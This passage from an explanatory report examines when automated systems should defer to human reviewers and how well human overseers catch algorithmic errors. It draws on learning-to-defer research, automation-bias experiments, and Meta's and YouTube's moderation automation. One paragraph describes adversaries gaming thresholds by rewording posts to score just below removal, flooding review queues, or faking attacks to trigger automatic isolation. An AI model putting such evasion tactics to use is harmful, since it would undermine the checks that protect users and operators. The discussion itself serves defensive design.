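Automatic isolation is by far the worst choice for the control-room server, even though the probability of attack is the same. If no analyst were available, the software should cut the server off only if the estimated probability of attack were above 80%.

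If an action is reversible, the software can act without waiting for the analyst. It could isolate the business server immediately and have her check afterwards. Suppose isolating a healthy server causes a loss of only 5 if she reconnects it within the hour. Suppose also that she wrongly keeps one healthy server in ten isolated, for a loss of 50, and wrongly reconnects one compromised server in ten, for a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.6 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50) + 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.7, slightly less than if the software asked her first. It stays at 9.7 however slow she would have been to stop the attack, provided she can still reconnect a healthy server within the hour.

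This only works if undoing the action undoes most of the harm. Restoring a post about a protest the day after the protest undoes very little of it, and isolating the control-room server for just five minutes may be enough to trip the process. Reversibility should therefore be measured by how much of the harm, *a*, remains after someone has corrected the mistake. That can be almost none of *a* in one case and almost all of it in another that looks the same on the operator's screen.

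### Training the software around the reviewer

So far e has been the same for every case, but real reviewers are better at some cases than others. A reviewer who knows Brazilian slang, for example, will make fewer mistakes on Brazilian posts. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that the software should take this into account. In their method, learning to defer, developers train a model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including those of the person who receives the deferred cases. Chow's rule, which gives every refusal the same fixed penalty, is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same every time.

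Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. A model should ordinarily hand over cases it is unsure about, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the model should decide. It should also defer more often than its own uncertainty suggests on illnesses the doctor knows well. They simulated three decision-makers: one highly accurate, one strongly biased against a group, and one inconsistent and less accurate overall than the model. Learning to defer improved the combined system's accuracy, fairness or both.

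Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors are equally bad and human review is free, the software should defer exactly when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about the particular case. They train a single model to do this by adding "defer" to its possible answers and using examples that record both the person's decision and the correct answer.

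Training the two parts together has an advantage over adding a review band to a finished classifier, because a small model can then spend its limited capacity on the kinds of case that the person won't handle. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With only 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.12% of the time, compared with 62.33% for a system whose parts were trained separately.

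The gain from joint training was much smaller on a task closer to moderation, which used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A classifier alone was right about 89.5% of the time. The researchers then simulated a reviewer who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English. The combined system reached 92.42% with separate training and 92.91% with joint training, so nearly all the improvement came from being able to defer to the reviewer.

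The tweet experiment also found a fairness problem that accuracy figures would not reveal. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by a gap of 0.226. The experiment paired it with a simulated reviewer who was equally reliable on both groups and had a gap of only 0.03. Under separate training, the combined system had a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's own, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. This can happen, for example, if the software sends the reviewer mostly doubtful tweets from one group, so that only that group benefits from her judgment. A platform would have to measure the fairness of the whole system to notice the problem.

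These reviewers were all simulated with fixed error rates, and a person who handles hundreds of posts a day is less predictable. Later research has made the models somewhat more realistic. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a cost of deferral that adds a fixed amount to a weighted penalty for the expert's errors, much like r and e here. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with deferral to one of several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary while the system continues to learn. Both settings resemble a moderation team, whose members work shifts and speak different languages, more closely than a single reviewer with a constant e does.

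### Marking out where the software may act

With a review band, the software's confidence determines who decides. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which people make that choice instead. Before the system goes live, they study how a model behaves and mark out the kinds of case on which they trust it. The model then decides those cases alone, and people or other software handle the rest.

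They tested the idea on toxic comments, using keywords to mark out the regions. Under a rule for a given word, the system reported a comment only if it contained the word and the model classified the comment as toxic. Reddit's volunteer moderators already write simpler rules, which catch every comment containing a word, whether the comment is an insult or a joke between friends.

The researchers recruited 240 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded six who did badly on simple test questions. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model had learned from. The other half worked with Reddit comments, which were new to the model, and it performed much worse on them. Within each half, three groups saw the model's judgements, two of them with explanations, and a fourth group wrote ordinary keyword rules without the model. Everyone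 had to write at least ten rules. They earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, which in effect set a equal to b.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the model was more precise inside the regions people had chosen than when it classified every comment. On Wikipedia, it was also more precise than the ordinary keyword rules. Some of the best rules used words that weren't swear words. "You" worked well on Wikipedia because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary remarks addressed to someone.

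On Reddit, the delegated rules did no better than the ordinary ones. People who saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse, apparently because they copied words from the list without checking how the model handled them. One common swear word was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where people also used it in friendly comments. So although people could find where a weak model worked best, it still wasn't good enough to be worth using.

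The participants weren't moderators, and most wrote only about ten rules in about ten minutes. The measures also covered only comments within the scope of the rules, so we can learn little from them about the abuse that the rules missed. Still, the alternative is to trust the model everywhere, and when Lai and colleagues tried a version of that on a live Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

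An infrastructure operator could delegate in the same way by allowing software to isolate office laptops but never a machine that controls a running process. This rule doesn't require an estimate of p and would have prevented the worst result in the table above. But it also stops the software from acting when an attack on the process is almost certain.

### Objections that change the numbers

The calculation treats a classifier's score as a probability, but often it isn't one. A score of 0.9 can be used as p only if nine in ten posts with that score break the rules. Lai and colleagues found that only 58% of the Reddit comments scoring above 0.93 were toxic. A platform using the limits from the first moderation example would have removed all of these comments automatically, although most belonged in the review band. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000)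 shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

The usual remedy is to have people judge a sample of posts at each score and replace the score with the proportion that broke the rules. The sample has to include posts outside the review band, because otherwise nobody learns how often the software is wrong when it is confident. Lykouris and Weng's method occasionally sends a post to review so that the software can learn from the result, with no more than one such post in the queue at a time. An infrastructure operator can't do the same for attacks. A company that has had three real intrusions in ten years has too few to check whether events scored 0.4 turn out to be attacks 40% of the time, so it should prefer choices that remain best over a wide range of p.

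The reviewer's error rate is also easy to underestimate, because the software and the reviewer tend to find the same cases hard. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of all posts but on 30% of those in the band, e should be 0.3, and the band should run from 0.35 to 0.65 rather than from 0.15 to 0.85. A second reviewer may help less than expected for the same reason. Two reviewers who each err on one post in ten will both be wrong on about one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but on closer to one in ten if they misread the same rule in the same way. Two reviewers in turn mistook the wampum belt post for hate speech. Automation bias can make a reviewer's errors match the software's even more closely.

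Even accurate scores cover only the kinds of case in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguous cases, in which the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which differ from everything in the training data. A review band is designed to catch ambiguous cases, but a novel case can score 0.99 or 0.01 and skip review. The paper lists broken sensors, gradual changes in the data and deliberately misleading inputs among the causes of novel cases. It also describes a separate filter that measures how closely each case resembles the training data and rejects those that differ too much before they reach the classifier. A platform or a plant would need both the review band and the filter.

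Adversaries complicate the decision by changing the numbers on purpose. Someone who knows that posts below 0.15 stay up can reword an insult until it scores 0.14. A group could also flood the review queue with borderline posts so that real violations wait longer. In network defence, an intruder who can't damage a plant directly might imitate an attack on the control-room server so that the automatic isolation does the damage. The value of p then depends on the policy itself, since a rule that isolates servers readily gives intruders a reason to trigger it. The operator can still compare expected losses, but has to account for how an opponent would respond to each policy and redo the comparison as opponents learn. Researchers have begun to study attacks on the deferral decision itself, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on making it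 robust to them.

### Objections to the method itself

Every threshold for automatic removal implies a ratio between a, the harm of silencing a post's author, and b, the harm of degrading the people it attacks. If a platform has no reviewers and removes posts automatically above 0.95, it is acting as if a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as a missed violation, because a/(a + b) = 0.95 only when a is 19 times b. Better data won't settle what the ratio should be, because the two harms have no common unit, but writing it down at least lets people argue about it.

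This is a good reply to someone who finds the comparison difficult, but not to someone who rejects it. NIST's rule that no security measure may impair safety forbids certain actions however much they would save, rather than just giving safety a very large weight. An operator can follow such a rule by first removing the forbidden options and then using the calculation to choose among the rest. People may also want a human to decide for reasons unrelated to error, and none of the six quantities represents those reasons.

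The most serious difficulty is that p makes sense only if there is a correct answer. Suppose ten careful reviewers read the post with the racist slogan, and six call it hate speech while four think it condemns racism. A p of 0.6 would then be the share of reviewers who call the post hate speech, not the probability that it is hate speech. The error rate e has no clear meaning either, since no one can show that the four are wrong. Lykouris and Weng set this problem aside by assuming that reviewers see a post's true harm, and Mozannar and Sontag do so by assuming that every tweet has a correct label.

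A platform could define the correct answer as whatever its final appeal body would decide. Both p and e would become measurable again, but they would measure agreement with that body, and a user who thinks the body's rule is unjust has no reason to care how accurately the software predicts its decisions. The problem is much smaller in a plant, where an inspection usually settles whether an alarm was false. When careful reviewers disagree about a post, another review mostly adds another opinion, and the platform may do better to ask the policy staff who wrote the rule.

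## How well human overseers catch algorithmic errors

To stop an algorithm's error, a human overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge it correctly, have the power to change the outcome, and use that power in time. The reviewer who upheld the removal of the wampum belt post had the power to restore it but judged it wrongly. The operator with two seconds to veto a shutdown also has the power to change the outcome but almost never has enough time to use it.

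A failure at any of the four steps lets the error through. If an overseer succeeds at each step nine times in ten, she stops only about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). She may also override correct decisions, so her net effect depends on how many errors she introduces as well as how many she corrects.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists assumptions that lead organisations to overlook these steps. They assume, for example, that a system will hand over unusual cases, that automation does not influence a person's judgement, and that operators have the authority and tools to overrule the system. The paper calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which naming an overseer on an organisation chart does not show.

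### Watching instead of doing

Psychologists described the difficulty of overseeing automated systems long before machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants whose designers had automated everything they could and left the remaining tasks to an operator, who had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. A more advanced system might make the operator's contribution more crucial, but it also gave the operator less practice at making it.

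An operator monitoring an automatic system will struggle to notice when it fails. Experiments on vigilance, which is sustained attention to something that rarely changes, showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect failures, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators log readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

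Judging the failure correctly is no easier. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching has to start working that out when the alarm sounds. The company also installed the computer because it decides better than she does, so it is unclear why anyone should believe her when she disagrees with it. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

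Then the operator has to act, with skills that fade when she doesn't use them. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps, but one who is out of practice may make it swing above and below the target, and may not know whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

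She suggested giving operators some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator time if that was impractical. She thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build a plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of process control and aviation, and not all of her argument applies to content moderation. Reviewers who check automated removals don't have to take manual control of a running process, but they do have to stay alert through hundreds of correct decisions and disagree with software that their employer may consider more accurate than they are.

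### Missed events and wrong commands

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured how much an automated aid affects a person's attention by comparing people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The details are in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*.

Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong command during six others.

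Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong commands, although their other instruments showed that the commands were wrong. Psychologists call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed commands commission errors. Automation bias produces both, since people can rely on an aid to alert them as well as to tell them what to do. A person can make a commission error because she never checks the other instruments, sees the contradiction but discounts it, or looks straight at it without taking it in.

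The students with the aid did better overall in this experiment, although people often cite it to show that automation makes operators worse. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without the aid. The aid was right about most events, so the correct responses it added outnumbered the errors it caused.

The aid gave the right prompt for 88 events, so a machine that always followed it would have scored 88. The students, who had perfectly accurate gauges, raised that score by less than one, because the errors they caught barely outnumbered the correct prompts they failed to follow. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

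Professionals make the same mistakes as students working for course credit, who may try less hard. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, reports that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

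Newer studies of doctors show a similar mix of help and harm. Wrong recommendations from software make radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI prevented about nine mistakes per hundred scans. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, fewer than two per hundred scans, to automation bias.

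### Better than the person, worse than the machine

The clinicians scored higher with the AI's help than without it, but that doesn't show that they did better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of this question before the spread of chatbots, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

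People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Two tasks from a single set of experiments show how both can be true. The AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
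| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people's accuracy rose by 14 points with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored four points higher still. Users overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. A company that compared only people's scores before and after would not see that the AI did better alone. In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made, since accuracy rose from 73% for the AI alone to 90% with their input.

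If a person working with an AI outperforms the person alone, the AI is helping. Outperforming the AI alone as well is a stronger result, because it shows that the person also contributes. The weaker result can still be the relevant one when a law or a company's principles rule out full automation, because the practical question is then whether the person does better with help.

The pattern in the two tasks held across the review. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 from the AI's level alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for anyone who wants a person to check a superior algorithm, because the overseer's judgement is weakest where the algorithm is furthest ahead.

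The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. For decisions between fixed options, people and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. Deciding whether to remove a post or isolate a server is a decision of this kind. For tasks such as writing or making images, they did better by 0.19, although that average rested on only 34 results and could have arisen by chance.

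Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The main pattern is probably not an artefact, though, because it matches the 2024 review, for which the researchers collected the data conventionally.

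Both reviews measure something slightly different from oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the person made every final decision after seeing the AI's advice. An overseer on the loop, who can ignore most cases, has fewer chances to make a good decision worse. An average over ordinary cases is also weak evidence about a disaster that happens once in ten years. Preventing one such disaster could justify many small losses.

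### Does more automation make failures worse?

Suppose an engineer can design software either to suggest a valve setting for the operator to apply or to apply the setting itself. Under the four-stage scheme described earlier, the second design has a higher degree of automation. It should save the operator work on an ordinary day but may leave her less prepared when the software goes wrong.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to look for this trade-off. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but makes operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. This is what Bainbridge's argument predicts.

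Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. They think that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can reliably predict behaviour in a control room from experiments on simpler tasks. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they observe.

Several more specific differences could explain the conflict. Nuclear operators work in crews and rehearse failures, whereas participants in laboratory experiments often work alone on a task they have just learned. A plant is also already so automated that changing one function may hardly alter the operator's job. Simulator studies can usually recruit only a few professional crews, so they might miss a modest effect. A study that gave enough trained crews the same failure under different degrees of automation would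 help separate these explanations.

For now, the laboratory results are probably a better guide to content moderation than to nuclear control rooms. A content reviewer handles short, repetitive cases alone, much like a participant in an experiment. A plant manager has reason to suspect the trade-off but should test for it with the plant's own operators, because neither set of results gives a figure that applies directly to another plant.

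### Systems that are nearly always right

An overseer who hasn't seen a mistake for a month has less reason to keep looking than one who sees a mistake every hour. Experiments generally support this, since people detect a larger share of a system's failures when the system is less reliable. Some human factors researchers have therefore come to believe that the hardest systems to supervise are those that are nearly always right.

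They therefore recommend letting an algorithm take over a high-stakes decision only if it is considerably better than a skilled person, because human complacency then does little harm. Otherwise, designers should divide the task, leaving some parts entirely to near-perfect software and the rest entirely to people. In some cases, designers could also use a tool so obviously fallible that nobody would trust it blindly.

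Some illustrative figures show where the argument is right and where it goes too far.

| Errors the system makes per 1,000 decisions | Share the overseer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 30 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 |

Replacing the first system with the second halves the software's errors, but more errors get through because the overseer relaxes. The researchers describe this danger, and a company that tested only the software would miss it. The third system is the hardest to supervise, yet it lets the fewest errors through. Difficulty of supervision is therefore a reason to test the software and its overseer together, but it doesn't prove that a system is unsafe.

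Requiring a system to outperform a person can also exclude useful combinations of the two. If an expert working alone makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, the second system fails the standard with its 50, yet the system and its overseer together let through only 35. A designer also cannot predict from a system's reliability alone whether supervision will work. In the hotel review and bird experiments, the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people made its decisions worse on the task they were less skilled at and much better on the other.

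Dividing the task between software and people is better advice. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidental injuries, handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it designed software that could accept simple claims, such as one for stitches after a cut, but could not decline any. Claims the software couldn't accept went to a person. Staff didn't have to monitor many correct decisions to find a rare mistake, and a mistaken acceptance cost the agency money without depriving an injured person of treatment.

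Experiments give this approach some support. In the 2026 review, having people and AI handle separate parts of the work was associated with better results than people alone or the better of the two alone. However, the studies varied widely, and only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The New Zealand design also depends on one kind of decision rarely hurting anyone. Platforms have no such decision for hate speech, because wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up both hurt someone.

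### Asking for proof first

Governments have often assumed that human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on the use of algorithms by public bodies. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that people could oversee the algorithms, and argues that most research suggests people cannot do so reliably.

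Green argues that these oversight policies therefore do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, and that person may then take the blame for the ones she misses. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

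The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that Green is too pessimistic about oversight in general, because people who are better than the AI at a task tend to improve its decisions. But this strengthens his case for evidence, since an agency can't know whether its staff will improve the software's decisions until it has measured the staff, the software and the two together.

The test would have to resemble the real job. Suppose staff catch 80% of errors in a quiet room, with ten minutes per case and an error in one case out of five. They may catch far fewer with one minute per case and an error in one case out of a thousand. Green's proposal also needs a fair comparison with the agency's current practice, since unaided officials make mistakes too. If only the new arrangement has to be proven, the agency could end up keeping an old one that is worse.

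### Planting errors

Real errors may be too rare for a platform to measure how well reviewers catch them. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 automated removals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will see a real mistake about once every two and a half days. If the platform plants eight known mistakes a day in her queue, she has a reason to stay alert and will see 160 of them in 20 working days. If she catches 80, the platform can estimate that she catches half of such mistakes, give or take about eight percentage points.

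Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A platform can partly meet this objection by telling reviewers that it plants mistakes and identifying each one after they have answered, so that they don't blame the software. The planted mistakes must also be as hard to spot as the real ones, because a reviewer who restores every holiday photograph wrongly labelled as violent might still miss every wrongly flagged post that quotes a slur to condemn it.

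Testing operators with a false reading in a working plant could cause a real emergency, so such tests belong in a simulator. But operators in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, and the results probably overstate how well they would notice a fault during a routine shift.

Planting errors also makes reviewers accountable for their work, which may itself help. In one line of experiments, people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. But in a hiring study described by BrainFacts, emphasising to users that the final decision was their responsibility did not help. Knowing that someone will check their answers may affect reviewers more than being told they are responsible for them.

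### Extra checks, training and a first opinion

In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, and some received a prompt to "verify" with each of the aid's commands. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did the prompt. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A partner with nothing else to do might have helped more, although people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

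Training had a limited effect. Students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong commands, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the system did not announce. Telling students only that they must verify the commands produced no clear improvement. A warning may help someone question a message, but there is no message to question when the system does not announce an event.

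Another remedy is to have the person decide before she sees the algorithm's answer. This protects the second of the four steps, because her judgement can't follow a recommendation she hasn't seen. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) notes that effective assessment requires a capacity for judgement at least partly independent of the system. But deciding every case independently gives up most of the time that the software was supposed to save. It also doesn't settle whose answer should stand when the two differ, and the hotel review results suggest it shouldn't always be the person's.

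A platform could instead ask for independent decisions only on a random sample, like the one it needs to check the software's scores, and have a specialist examine the disagreements. That would not protect users whose posts fell outside the sample.

### Workload and the design of the job

According to the 2010 review, complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention, which suggests limiting an overseer's other duties. But Bainbridge's operator loses concentration because so little happens. A sensible workload would therefore include enough difficult work to occupy the overseer and enough time to do it properly. The European Union paper also recommends sufficient time for review. The time needed depends on the task, and an organisation could estimate it by giving staff the same planted errors at different speeds.

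In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three participants with backgrounds in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check how OpenAI's o4-mini had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the model's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. These are opinions, however, and the preferred approaches might not catch more errors, since someone who checks only borderline grades will miss an answer that the model has confidently misgraded.

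Overseers are often shown explanations of an algorithm's decisions, but the evidence on whether these help is mixed. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 review associated them with larger gains over people working alone. The European Union paper recommends that systems explain their decisions, but also lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption. These positions are compatible if overseers need some explanation to judge a case but can still accept a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. In the hiring study, showing ratings on several factors worked better than showing a single overall score, perhaps because it gave people something specific to disagree with.

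Most of this research consists of short laboratory studies, but a 2026 study by Faas and colleagues followed people at work for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their feedback had any effect.

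The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a way to share examples with colleagues gave them a sense of community. Both changes could help tutors stay attentive, but the study examined how they experienced the work and didn't measure the share of errors they caught. Its sample of eight people was also too small for statistical tests.

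The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and the researchers concluded that no interface could fix this. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before it changed what students saw, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors found and reported problems, but they had little power to correct the system and almost no chance to learn whether their judgements were right. A content reviewer who never learns the outcome of appeals is in much the same position.

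## Removing posts and accounts on large platforms

In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic closed offices, large platforms sent many of their human moderators home and let software decide more cases alone. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms made the change rapidly. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued at the time that the new processes should be transparent and easy to appeal against.

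YouTube's published figures for that spring come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because its reviewers worked normally for most of the first quarter and were largely absent in the second.

| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6.1 million | About 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |
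| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 25% | About 50% |

Users appealed roughly 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled in the second. This suggests that a larger share of the removals were mistakes. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from replacing people with software, because YouTube also effectively lowered its threshold for removal. With few reviewers available, it had to choose between leaving up more harmful videos and taking down more harmless ones, and it chose to take down more, especially where a video might endanger children or promote violent extremism. That would have produced more false positives even with a full staff of reviewers. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, who may have caught mistakes that would otherwise have stood.

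These figures also can't be used to calculate how many removals were wrong in total. Users didn't appeal about 97% of removals, though some of those users probably had a good case. To estimate the total, YouTube would have needed people to judge a random sample of the removed videos.

YouTube limited the damage from its mistakes by generally withholding strikes for videos that no person had reviewed and by continuing to have people review appeals. Later in 2020, it returned more of the initial decisions to human reviewers. Meta, by contrast, is now shifting to its language models the kind of case that older software used to pass to a person.

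### What Meta leaves to people

In January 2025 Meta narrowed what its automated systems look for, in order to reduce wrongful removals. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the systems were to concentrate on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and Meta would review lesser ones only when users reported them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the changes made to reduce mistakes increased the amount of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

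Meta also began to say that language models could do better than its reviewers in "select policy areas", as it put it in a 2025 statement quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. By March 2026 it was planning to use such models across its apps.

According to Meta's documents from that month, human experts write the policies, train and test the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. On its policy page, Meta includes among these "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" and informing the police when the law requires it. But in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, an announcement published with that page, Meta (2026) promised only that people would "continue to play a key role" in such decisions, which could mean they only prepare the file or advise.

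The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report that language models had replaced people on roughly half of all review requests at Meta in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

These percentages apply to the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, and software already decided most of the others. If the platform in the earlier example, which needed 750 reviewers a day for its doubtful posts, gave half of those posts to a language model, it would still need 375 reviewers. If it gave the model 90%, it would need 75. Platforms cut outside contractors first. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture among the companies that have supplied Meta's reviewers.

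The Financial Times reported that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason. Cost would be a legitimate reason to narrow the review band, but it would not be evidence for Meta's claim that the models are more accurate.

Indian government officials, rather than Meta's reviewers or classifiers, effectively decide some of Meta's removals. The Indian Express' *March to July, Government sent one blocking order to social media firms* reports that Meta has connected its systems to an Indian government portal for blocking orders. Once an official uploads an order, Meta's system takes the content down without a separate human review by the company. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation objects that nobody at Meta checks whether the official has the required rank or has given reasons.

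According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026), Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under Indian law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,400 in the previous six months. In most cases, Meta had to act on its own initiative, including by blocking identical copies. One official's mistake could therefore spread to identical copies, as the reviewer's mistake about the Colombian police cartoon did.

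### 13% fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence for the change is an internal test. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the fullest wording of the claim, in which Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations.

If both figures come from the same set of posts, together they are better evidence than either alone. Moving a threshold usually improves one figure and worsens the other, so a gain on both suggests that the model distinguishes violations from permitted posts more accurately.

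Meta has published so little about the test that it is hard to say more. Infobae could find no description of how Meta ran it, what counted as a mistake or which languages it covered, and no independent verification. The base rate is also missing, so a 13% reduction could mean going from 100 mistakes per 1,000 posts to 87, or from 10 to just under 9.

A model's average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a test contains 9,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Amharic, and human reviewers get 10% wrong in each language.

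| | Human mistakes | Model mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 English posts | 900 | 675 |
| 1,000 Amharic posts | 100 | 195 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but almost twice as many in Amharic. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but a system that can process a language may still not match a good reviewer in it. Only results for each language would show whether Meta's users face a problem like the one in the table.

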